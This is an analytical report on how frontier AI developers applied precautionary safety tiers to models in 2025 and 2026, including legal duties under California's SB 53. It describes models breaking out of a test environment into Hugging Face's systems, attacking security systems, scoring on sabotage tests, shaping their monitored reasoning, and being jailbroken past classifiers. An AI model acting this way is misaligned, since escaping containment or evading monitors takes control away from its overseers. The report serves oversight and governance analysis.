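California's Senate Bill 53 turned some of these promises into legal duties at the start of 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law also partly fills the gap left by the internal channels by protecting employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger to the authorities, even if the company has broken none of its own rules.

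The duty covers whichever document the developer publishes for the purpose. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says in a footnote that it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI likewise uses its Frontier Governance Framework for regulators and keeps the Preparedness Framework as company policy. It is therefore far from clear that California could penalise either company for departing from its better-known policy.

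Even where the law applies, a developer can change its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A broad clause is also much easier to comply with than a narrow one, so a law that enforces whatever a company writes gives the company a reason to commit to less. Under Anthropic's old default, a prosecutor could have checked whether the company had made the required showing and, if not, whether it had applied the ASL-3 safeguards. A clause that relies on "holistic judgment" gives a prosecutor far less to check. Even fairly specific wording can leave room for argument, as the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

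*Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports, citing the 2 November filing, that Anthropic was considering a policy update to preserve human control over the development of its models. The company had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if that became technically possible.

Anthropic may have disclosed its November declaration more because of securities law than because of safety law. A company that sells shares can be liable for misleading investors about a material risk, and Anthropic revised its account of this risk twice in fifteen days. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The safety policy allowed Anthropic to wait until the next Risk Report to tell the public that it had met the threshold.

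## Models placed in the higher tier without proof that they belonged there

Between May 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released several models under a higher tier's safeguards without finding that the models had reached that tier's threshold. In the same period, Google reported that one of its models might have set off a warning. The companies differed in how strong their claims were and in what share of the higher tier's duties they took on.

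| Model | Date | Area | Developer's claim | Duties that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Not yet determined" whether it needs ASL-3 | All of ASL-3, and a check that ASL-4 is unnecessary |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" that it is High | Safeguards against misuse; unclear whether security met the High standard |
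| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Same weapons as Claude Opus 4 | May have reached an alert threshold | An assessment and a response plan |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | Cybersecurity | "Cannot rule out" that it is High | Safeguards against misuse, but not those against misalignment |

### Claude Opus 4 and the whole of ASL-3

Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model it released before Claude Opus 4, did not need ASL-3 safeguards. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began building them anyway because it thought its next models were increasingly likely to reach the weapons threshold. It therefore had them in place when it released Claude Opus 4.

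Most of the tests in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) were biological. They included long virology tasks, attempts to get around the screening of DNA orders, and trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic could not rule out from these results that the model had reached the lower weapons threshold.

When Anthropic announced that it would apply ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed that standard. According to Anthropic's own summary of its policy, that uncertainty made ASL-3 compulsory. Yet Anthropic presented the decision as voluntary, writing that it had "proactively decided" on ASL-3 and that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed.

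A developer that volunteers for the higher tier can leave when it likes, but the default clause required Anthropic to show first that its model was well short of the threshold. Anthropic wrote that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 "has not surpassed" the threshold, which is easier to show because a model just below the threshold would qualify. Anthropic does not appear to have removed or adjusted the protections on that basis.

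The deployment safeguards were narrow. Classifiers, small models that check text, screened users' messages and Claude Opus 4's responses, and blocked help with extended weapons work. They were not designed to block single, publicly available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards on question after question, and planned to train new classifiers on imitations of any they found. Under its safeguards plan, Anthropic could give some users access to models without the classifiers' restrictions.

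Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people had to authorise access to the model's weights. The company also began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, which would give security staff time to notice.

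Anthropic therefore applied both the ASL-3 deployment and security standards, and it also ruled out the need for ASL-4. This is the only one of the four cases in which "treat as" clearly meant doing everything a proven crossing would have required.

### ChatGPT agent as a rehearsal

OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry, but *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025), a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, found that its test results were similar to those of earlier models such as o3. OpenAI had found o3 to be below High in April.

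OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August, probably with its next models in mind. In its card for GPT-5, OpenAI said it did so "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates" (quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026). Anthropic similarly said that its decision on Claude Opus 4 let it test and refine its protections before it needed them.

These designations were partly a way to practice using safeguards. That is a good reason to switch safeguards on early, since a company that waits for proof will first use them on a model known to be dangerous. But a developer could practice on almost any model, so the choice of ChatGPT agent is weak evidence of what it could do. OpenAI's staff did think the model itself posed some danger, and one of them, quoted by Fortune (2025), said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release it without comprehensive safeguards.

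OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and flagged suspicious ones for experts to review. A two-stage monitor checked conversations as they happened. A fast classifier identified those on relevant subjects, and a slower reasoning model then determined whether the user could see the answer.

The High tier also requires security controls, and the AI Lab Watch review noted that OpenAI did not say whether it had implemented them. The reviewer added that the standard was so vague that an outsider could hardly have disproved a claim to have met it. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI applied all of the tier's requirements when it treated the model as High.

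### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and the alert threshold

Google did not place its 2025 models in a higher tier the way Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. It concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL) for weapons. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted by MIT, quotes Google's explanation that its models produced detailed technical knowledge but that none "consistently or completely enables progress through key bottleneck stages".

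Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) followed on 1 August. The Decoder reports that Google carried out a full safety review because Deep Think showed "exceptional differences" from earlier models, and that the review found the model may have reached the alert threshold for the first weapons CCL.

Google's claim about Deep Think was much weaker than "treat as High", because Google was unsure whether the model had reached even the alert threshold, let alone the CCL. But The Decoder wrote that the model had "crossed a critical threshold in some risk areas", which readers could easily mistake for a finding that it had reached the CCL.

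An alert also committed Google only to an assessment and a response plan, which is less than Anthropic's clause or OpenAI's practice would have required.

### Why OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the designation far more precisely than the ChatGPT agent card did. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid notice. It chose a benchmark for each skill and set a warning score for it.

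A model must do well on all three benchmarks to be High, but doing well does not prove that it is High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI wrote that it could not be certain the model had High capabilities but that it "cannot rule out the possibility", which is the reasoning of a rule-out policy. OpenAI used the same words about Astra six months later.

The model's clearest gain was on Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks. It succeeded at least once in 12 of them, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it detected without being told that a server was running a modified program, found a copy, worked out how the program functioned and used it to break in. Earlier models had done this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

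Other results were less alarming. The two models performed equally well on professional hacking puzzles. On CVE-Bench, which measures how reliably a model exploits known types of flaw in web applications, the new model scored 90 per cent and the old one 87. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102. Irregular, a security firm, found the new model slightly worse than its predecessor at research on software vulnerabilities. The new model also failed every challenge in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests long, multi-stage attacks.

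OpenAI responded with safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests and adapted the two-stage monitor from ChatGPT agent. It sent some risky traffic to a weaker model and asked people who often did advanced security work to verify their identity. According to Fortune (2026), it also held back full API access, which would have let customers automate their use of the model at scale.

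These safeguards offered some protection but could be bypassed. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six complete ones. Britain's AI Security Institute developed another in about ten hours. That jailbreak obtained prohibited answers to about 78 per cent of the institute's test requests when allowed up to 200 tries. The monitor also raised many false alarms, and on a deliberately hard test set only about a quarter of the responses it flagged should have been flagged. OpenAI judged the risk sufficiently minimised because attackers would still have to get past its other safeguards.

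### The Midas Project's complaint

OpenAI's 2025 framework also requires safeguards against misalignment when the company makes large-scale internal use of a model in the High tier for cybersecurity. They are meant to stop a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages their research. Within days of the release, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of leaving out these safeguards.

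Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog group considered this a breach of California's Senate Bill 53. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write their own rules and change them as needed.

OpenAI did not claim to have the safeguards. It had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months, but only after the fact. OpenAI concedes in its system card that this monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report" on internal risks.

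OpenAI argued that the framework did not require the safeguards. In a note in the same card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model needed them. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, and told Nolan it was confident it had complied with the law.

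Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

The critics have the better case on the text. OpenAI acknowledged how its sentence reads, and it published its narrower reading on the day it needed that reading. The AI Lab Watch review had already raised the critics' worry in July 2025, complaining that it was unclear which capabilities triggered the misalignment safeguards and that OpenAI didn't seem to measure autonomy, apparently the most important capability.

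OpenAI's reading describes the danger better. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its goal after an hour is unlikely to escape from the company's computers or run a long campaign of sabotage. A rule written today might well include autonomy as a condition.

### One model, two standards of proof

The condition added a second question, whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI handled doubt about it differently. OpenAI could not rule out High hacking ability, so it assumed that the model had it. It also had no robust test for long-range autonomy, but it treated the model as lacking that ability, based on stand-in benchmarks, its staff's judgement and the absence of evidence to the contrary.

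The same system card contains evidence on both sides. OpenAI wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis, although the center's experts directed that work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, scored the model 0.88 out of 1 on its ability to sabotage AI research, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model can't do, as OpenAI's did.

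In OpenAI's favour, the model failed completely on CyScenarioBench, which suggests that it could not sustain a long attack. Apollo's tasks were short, and its testers had told the model to commit sabotage. Apollo also found that the model rarely acted deceptively. Still, the evidence on autonomy was mixed, and under a rule-out standard, mixed evidence would have been enough to require the safeguards.

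OpenAI could also have argued that it had applied every High safeguard voluntarily and was free to leave one out, though it doesn't appear to have done so. The duties in its framework apply to models that reach High, and OpenAI had never found that GPT-5.3-Codex did. This argument would have protected OpenAI legally, but it would also have meant that "treat as High" placed no obligation on the company.

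California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed by early December.

The dispute resumed in July, after OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models had reportedly worked independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). Johnston argued that this met even OpenAI's reading of the rule and asked "where are the safeguards now".

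OpenAI described part of an answer on 18 August. It had not previously monitored every training run and every use of models with tools. It now required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools for models at least as capable as Sol. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This is much closer to a safeguard than the February monitoring was, though a capable model could do a lot of damage in an hour. OpenAI had also promised in February to make its reading explicit in a future version of the framework, which it has not yet published.

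### GPT-5 leaves the higher tier

OpenAI has reversed one precautionary designation. On 17 March 2026, it added a section to the GPT-5.4 Thinking card concluding that GPT-5 "in fact did not reach High capability in biology". OpenAI relied mainly on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with chatbots were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without them.

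OpenAI called this compelling evidence. That is too strong, because the trial was too small to rule out a large benefit and GPT-5 became available only partway through. OpenAI acknowledged that people might do better under more favourable conditions but said that this "is not the relevant standard". Elsewhere in the same card, it described its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do.

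OpenAI also shifted the burden of proof. It had put GPT-5 in the higher tier without definitive evidence that the model belonged there, then took it out because the evidence "does not support classifying GPT-5 as Bio High". Under Anthropic's old clause, an inconclusive trial would not have been enough to justify taking a model out of the higher tier.

The conclusion that GPT-5 wasn't High had a practical benefit for a new model, GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI reasoned that mini was about as good at biology as GPT-5, so it wasn't High either. The table compares the two models' scores with those of human experts and the larger GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI continued to treat as High. Figures in brackets count a model's refusals as correct answers, in case a jailbreak could have made the model answer correctly.

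| Biology test | Expert score | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 22.1% (median) | 41.9% | 46.5% (47.0%) | 50.4% |
| Correcting published protocols | 54% (consensus) | 36.7% | 33.6% (34.2%) | 42.5% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% (consensus) | 74.3% | 71.7% (77.8%) | 65.0% (83.8%) |
| Correcting unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 32.8% | 31.9% (33.1%) | 35.8% (38.9%) |

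Mini scores below GPT-5 on three of the four tests using the plain scores, but above it on three of the four using the bracketed scores. OpenAI reasonably decided that these differences were too small to outweigh the laboratory trial, but mini's rating then depended almost entirely on a trial that had not included it. Mini still received OpenAI's full safety training.

OpenAI did not issue a separate conclusion about ChatGPT agent. If the trial shows that GPT-5 fell below the High threshold, most earlier OpenAI models probably did too, though ChatGPT agent had tools that the trial's participants may not have used. OpenAI kept treating its later, stronger models as High in biology.

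### High in cybersecurity becomes routine

In cybersecurity, each new flagship inherited the designation. The table follows it from the last Codex model below High.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released under High cyber safeguards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyber Range attacks completed, out of 15 | 8 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% | 86% | Slightly above earlier models |
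| CyScenarioBench challenges solved | Not reported | None | 5 of 11 | 7 of 11 |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, does not fit OpenAI's explanation well. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, and CVE-Bench was its test of consistency. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly lower on that test, yet OpenAI said, in the same words it had used before, that the model met all its warning thresholds. OpenAI may have judged consistency on more than one benchmark, or it may have reused the sentence without checking it against the new score. Any error would have been on the side of caution.

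A month after it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking the same designation but changed the safeguards that came with it. OpenAI stopped sending suspicious users to a weaker model. Instead, it blocked individual messages for some customers and relied on later enforcement against accounts for others.

By April, the evidence looked more like proof. GPT-5.5 ran multi-day research campaigns against widely used software and found credible flaws, though it did not produce a complete working attack. OpenAI called this "important evidence that GPT-5.5 has High cybersecurity capability". Irregular believed the model might remove some bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which is close to OpenAI's definition of High. OpenAI still wrote that it was "treating" GPT-5.5 as High. It had little reason to settle whether the model met the definition, because finding that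 it did would not have required safeguards beyond those OpenAI already claimed to have.

The designation also spread to cheaper and faster models. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, covers the first quick-response model that OpenAI treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) extended the same treatment to Sol and two smaller models. OpenAI's safeguards for Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but also obstructed more legitimate users.

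OpenAI also reported in that card that Sol could not carry out autonomous attacks on well-defended targets from start to finish. It disclosed the Hugging Face breach later the same month. The breach makes a mistaken High designation look much less likely for Sol than it had for GPT-5.3-Codex, but since a stronger model took part, it does not prove that the tests of Sol were wrong.

Anthropic's designation stayed in place without a comparable confirmation, and the company kept ASL-3 for the stronger Opus models that followed. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate assessment of the company's next flagship model.

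## Whether the default holds when the higher-tier safeguards do not exist yet

Anthropic had ASL-3 protections working when it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had built safeguards against misuse by the time it released ChatGPT agent. Neither company had to stop work on a model whose tier was uncertain while it built the next tier's safeguards. A sceptic could say that both examples only show that developers are cautious when caution requires little sacrifice. Anthropic's ASL-4 and OpenAI's Critical tier are a harder test because the companies had not worked out what those tiers would require.

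### The readiness hypothesis

The sceptic claims that when test results leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold, the developer applies the default if the next tier's safeguards are ready. If they aren't, on this view, the developer finds that the model is below the threshold, changes the rule, or softens what the rule requires. Safeguards count as ready if the developer has specified them and either has them running or could within days.

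The hypothesis describes what developers do, whatever their motives, so it applies equally to a company that drops an unworkable rule for good reasons and to one that drops the rule to release a product.

The hypothesis can be tested only when the doubt arises before the higher-tier safeguards exist. If Heron's developer already has the higher tier running when the laboratory results come in, its decision to use that tier fits both the hypothesis and the opposite view, that the developer would have stopped work to build the safeguards if it had needed to. If the safeguards don't exist yet, the hypothesis gains support when the developer takes one of the three exits and loses support when the developer holds back the work that needs the safeguards until they exist.

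A fair test of the hypothesis is whether risky work continued without the safeguards it needed. Counting anything short of a total shutdown as a softened consequence would make the hypothesis impossible to refute.

### Interim measures in Anthropic's version 2.2

Anthropic's 2025 policy covered the case where required safeguards were not ready, but only for ASL-3. Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if it decided that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and could not implement them immediately. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that were faster or simpler to implement than the standard but gave the same level of assurance. For a released model, these might include blocking some of its answers, sending questions in one field to a weaker model, or making automated monitoring more sensitive. To protect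 the model's weights, the company might move them to an isolated network used for nothing else.

A simpler measure could be as safe as the full standard and differ mostly in how much legitimate use it prevents. For example, a developer without a classifier that can tell ordinary virology from weapons work could refuse every virology question, which would block the weapons work but make the model useless to vaccine researchers.

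If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic had to withdraw the model and replace it with one below the threshold or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also could not train another model of equal or greater capability until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected that it would rarely need the harsher steps.

On paper, the ASL-3 default applied whether or not the safeguards were ready. The weak points were that the policy set no deadline for replacing interim measures with the ASL-3 standard, and that the same two officers judged whether those measures gave equal assurance. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the plan but did not have to approve it.

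ASL-4 had no such arrangement. Anthropic could deploy or store a model under ASL-3 only after confirming that it was far enough below the next set of thresholds. A model that failed this check met neither of the policy's conditions for storage, and there was no ASL-4 standard to move it to. Read literally, the policy did not allow Anthropic to keep the model. The company would surely have found another solution, but a rule this severe gives the people applying it a strong reason to conclude that the model is still far below the threshold.

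### The security amendment of May 2025

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic first activated ASL-3. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covered, including an engineer who could request an hour of access to the relevant servers. The standard still covered other insiders, such as an accountant who tried to steal the weights.

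The timing fits the hypothesis, since Anthropic made the standard easier to meet shortly before adopting it. Anthropic already had a procedure for falling short of the standard, but using it would have meant telling the board and the trust that ASL-3 was not fully in place. Amending the standard made that disclosure unnecessary.

This evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed whether it would have failed the older standard, so outsiders can't tell whether it was ready only because of the amendment. Its stated reason for the change, that a jailbreak is a likelier route to a weapon than theft by an insider, is sound regardless of when the change was made. The amended standard still covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. But the episode shows that a developer partly controls what "ready" means, because it can move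 the standard closer to the safeguards it has.

### ASL-4 and the rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic defined its lower tiers in detail and intentionally left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what such models could do. In version 2.2, it wanted models that could dramatically accelerate AI research to have at least enough security to stop states from stealing their weights, and thought they might need more. It committed to describing each tier's safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the corresponding threshold.

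Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026 without having published an ASL-4 standard. Until then, it had found each new model to be below the thresholds that would have required one, though it was less confident in that finding for Claude Opus 4.6 than it wanted to be.

The company gave three reasons for the rewrite, which it said together created a structural problem. Its test results were too ambiguous to persuade other companies and governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and the federal government had made little progress on safety. The protections it had planned for the higher tiers were also very hard, and possibly impossible, for one company to provide.

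Anthropic foresaw the last difficulty in 2023. It hoped that by the time models became so capable, the world would see the danger and governments would help put the safeguards in place. That did not happen, and a single company cannot put some of the safeguards in place alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report on the security of model weights, which says that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

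Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, which would have kept its default clause intact on paper. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy and chose instead to admit the problem and change the rule before its models reached those levels.

Anthropic's rewrite is the clearest evidence for the readiness hypothesis, because the company named unattainable safeguards as one of its reasons for changing the rule. But unreadiness does not explain the whole change. Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, so it could have kept the default for that tier and suspended it only for the tiers above. Instead, it kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the clause for every tier.

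For future safeguards, Anthropic now relies on a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals on which it grades its own progress. One goal is "moonshot" research into unprecedented levels of information security. Anthropic thinks public goals can put pressure on its staff as the old policy did, but the goals are not binding, and missing one would only lower the grade it gives itself. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would have had to restrict a model that lacked the required ASL-3 safeguards.

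### GPT-6 Astra in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI began to suspect that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, but its framework had no standard for Critical safeguards. OpenAI neither rewrote its rule nor concluded that Astra was below the threshold.

| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | Work stopped or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face breach | No announced finding | Stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet-connected tools, then restores this case by case; halts reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks |
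| 7 August | "Cannot rule out" Critical | Pauses Astra activities that don't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Runs some Astra training and tests under the new controls; keeps many workloads and its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold |
| 28 August | May be Critical | Restarts the large run |
| 1 September | Meets the Critical threshold | Still holds back some smaller experimental runs |
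| 3 September | Critical | Releases Astra |

Only part of this followed from the doubt about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the two-week halt together with the possible Critical finding, and noted that OpenAI had not previously paused parts of its development over safety concerns. But in its 1 September account, OpenAI linked the halt to the Hugging Face breach. The company wanted to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. The halt covered some of Astra's training, but OpenAI would presumably have ordered it regardless of Astra's test scores.

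The measures of 7 August are better evidence. OpenAI had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability, and it immediately announced a pause on any Astra activity that fell short of the new controls. From that date it also monitored every use of Astra with tools, citing the possible Critical capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company encrypted saved copies of the model and tightened access to them. Before staff could use a version as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use.

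The large training run for future versions of Astra is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because OpenAI identified work that needed safeguards it did not have and waited for them. OpenAI held the run back while it set "higher bars" for the safety and security of the training environment. It restarted the run three weeks after the first announcement, once those requirements were in place.

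OpenAI reported that these steps caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", though outsiders can't measure the delay to Astra because the company had not announced a release date. OpenAI put the compute used for monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, meaning the compute a model uses to produce its output. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as "a fifth of the machine", which is slightly too high, because monitoring adds 20 units to every 100 units of inference and so makes up a sixth of the combined 120. In a training run where inference makes up half the compute, monitoring adds about 10 per cent to the total.

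### A finding that OpenAI could have avoided

OpenAI also had evidence it could have used to argue that Astra was not Critical. In tests where experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas, it took 29 hours to break out of a browser. The browser version tested turned out to lack some of the protections in the public release, so the testers asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took 12 more hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

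These results are alarming, but it is not obvious that a browser and an operating system count as the "many hardened real-world critical systems" in OpenAI's definition. Irregular reported that Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. A company that wanted to avoid the higher tier could have used this evidence to make a reasonable case that Astra fell short of the threshold, but OpenAI concluded that Astra met it.

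The order of events partly supports the sceptic, though. OpenAI classified Astra as Critical four days after it restarted the large run and two days before the release. By then it believed its safeguards were sufficient, so the classification didn't stop anything. During the three weeks when the same classification might have triggered a general halt, the company said only that it couldn't rule Critical out.

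One innocent explanation is that the expert tests took time. Each attack took Astra less than two days, but experts also had to set up the systems, supervise the model and verify the results. OpenAI's account of the tests gives no dates, so the order of events doesn't show whether the company delayed the finding.

### The halt and the missing standard

OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI did not halt all development of Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described a plan to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. Twelve days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said that OpenAI and Anthropic were both taking precautions but "neither is stopping".

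Strictly, the instruction did not yet apply in August, because OpenAI had not found that Astra was Critical. The company's response was milder than a halt but arguably more sensible, since it let safety and alignment work resume first. A fairer test is whether risky work continued without the safeguards it needed. By OpenAI's own account it did not, because the work that continued had to meet the new controls.

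It is much harder to establish whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI published parts of such a standard in three places. On 18 August, it gave examples of its new security requirements for research, such as stronger isolation for model-written code and networks designed so that a single break-in does not give access to the internet. On 1 September, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities", it said its safeguards must robustly prevent attackers from using Astra against hardened systems and quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes on its own. Two days later, the system card summarised an internal Safeguards Report that OpenAI's leadership had accepted as sufficient.

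Apart from the 30-minute targets for monitoring alerts in the August post, these documents describe aims and measures without setting minimum requirements, such as how much effort a jailbreak must take, so none of them is a standard in the ordinary sense. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, and it does not appear to have published a consolidated Critical standard by early December.

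The halt instruction requires OpenAI to specify a standard but not to publish it, so an internal document could have satisfied this requirement. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI wrote it first and measured Astra's safeguards against it, or built what it could in a few weeks and judged that to be enough. This problem predates Astra, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already complained that the High standard's wording, "sufficiently minimizing the risk," sounds necessary and sufficient at any level of capability. Critical safeguards could meet that wording as easily as High ones, as long as OpenAI was satisfied with them.

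### How good the Critical safeguards were

The protections against misuse improved a great deal. Without its other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of adversarial prompts about cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. Four outside companies tested the model with those safeguards in place and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, but the company added protections against them.

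The safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour are harder to judge. In a test based on the Hugging Face breach, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56 per cent of runs, while Astra never tried. OpenAI later added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The commentary *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* mostly accepts that Astra is Critical but finds several claims about its alignment unjustified.

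Monitoring is supposed to catch what alignment training misses, and OpenAI acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Astra followed instructions about what to put in that reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, up from 48 per cent for Sol. Without writing down any reasoning, Astra could also solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, whereas Sol's limit was under 4 minutes. The institute did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors. For outside customers, the monitor runs while the model works and does not hold each action for approval, so harm can occur before the monitor stops it.

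OpenAI may still have been right that the remaining risk was small enough. Astra's case shows that the company waited for safeguards it considered adequate, which counts against the readiness hypothesis, but it is much weaker evidence that those safeguards were adequate for the risk.

### The same model in biology

In the same system card, OpenAI assessed whether Astra was Critical in biology, where it was much less prepared. It was only beginning to plan for that threshold and was still considering a list of safeguards. OpenAI found that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical.

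OpenAI based this on four tests of how well a model can predict the results of biological experiments, three of them new. The table gives Astra's best score on each test, counting versions trained to be less likely to refuse.

| Biology test | Warning level | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging of a modified virus used in gene therapy | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
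| Ability of bat coronaviruses to enter cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Astra scored below every warning level, most of them by a wide margin, and did no better than Sol on the virus-packaging test. The finding looks reasonable, but it is also what the readiness hypothesis predicts. OpenAI chose the warning levels itself and said that three were difficult to set, though a survey of 14 outside experts informed those three. There was also some evidence against the finding. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, found that Astra gave the first answer it had seen earn full marks on a test of evading DNA-order screening, although its experts doubted that the method would work well in practice.

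Astra's rating in AI self-improvement is harder to explain under the hypothesis. The High tier there requires only security controls, which OpenAI had just strengthened, so a precautionary designation would have added little burden. Astra fixed about 78 per cent of 41 real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days. OpenAI nevertheless judged that this result was below its warning level and that the model was not High. The company evidently doesn't apply the higher tier every time the added burden would be small.

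### Hugging Face as a rival explanation

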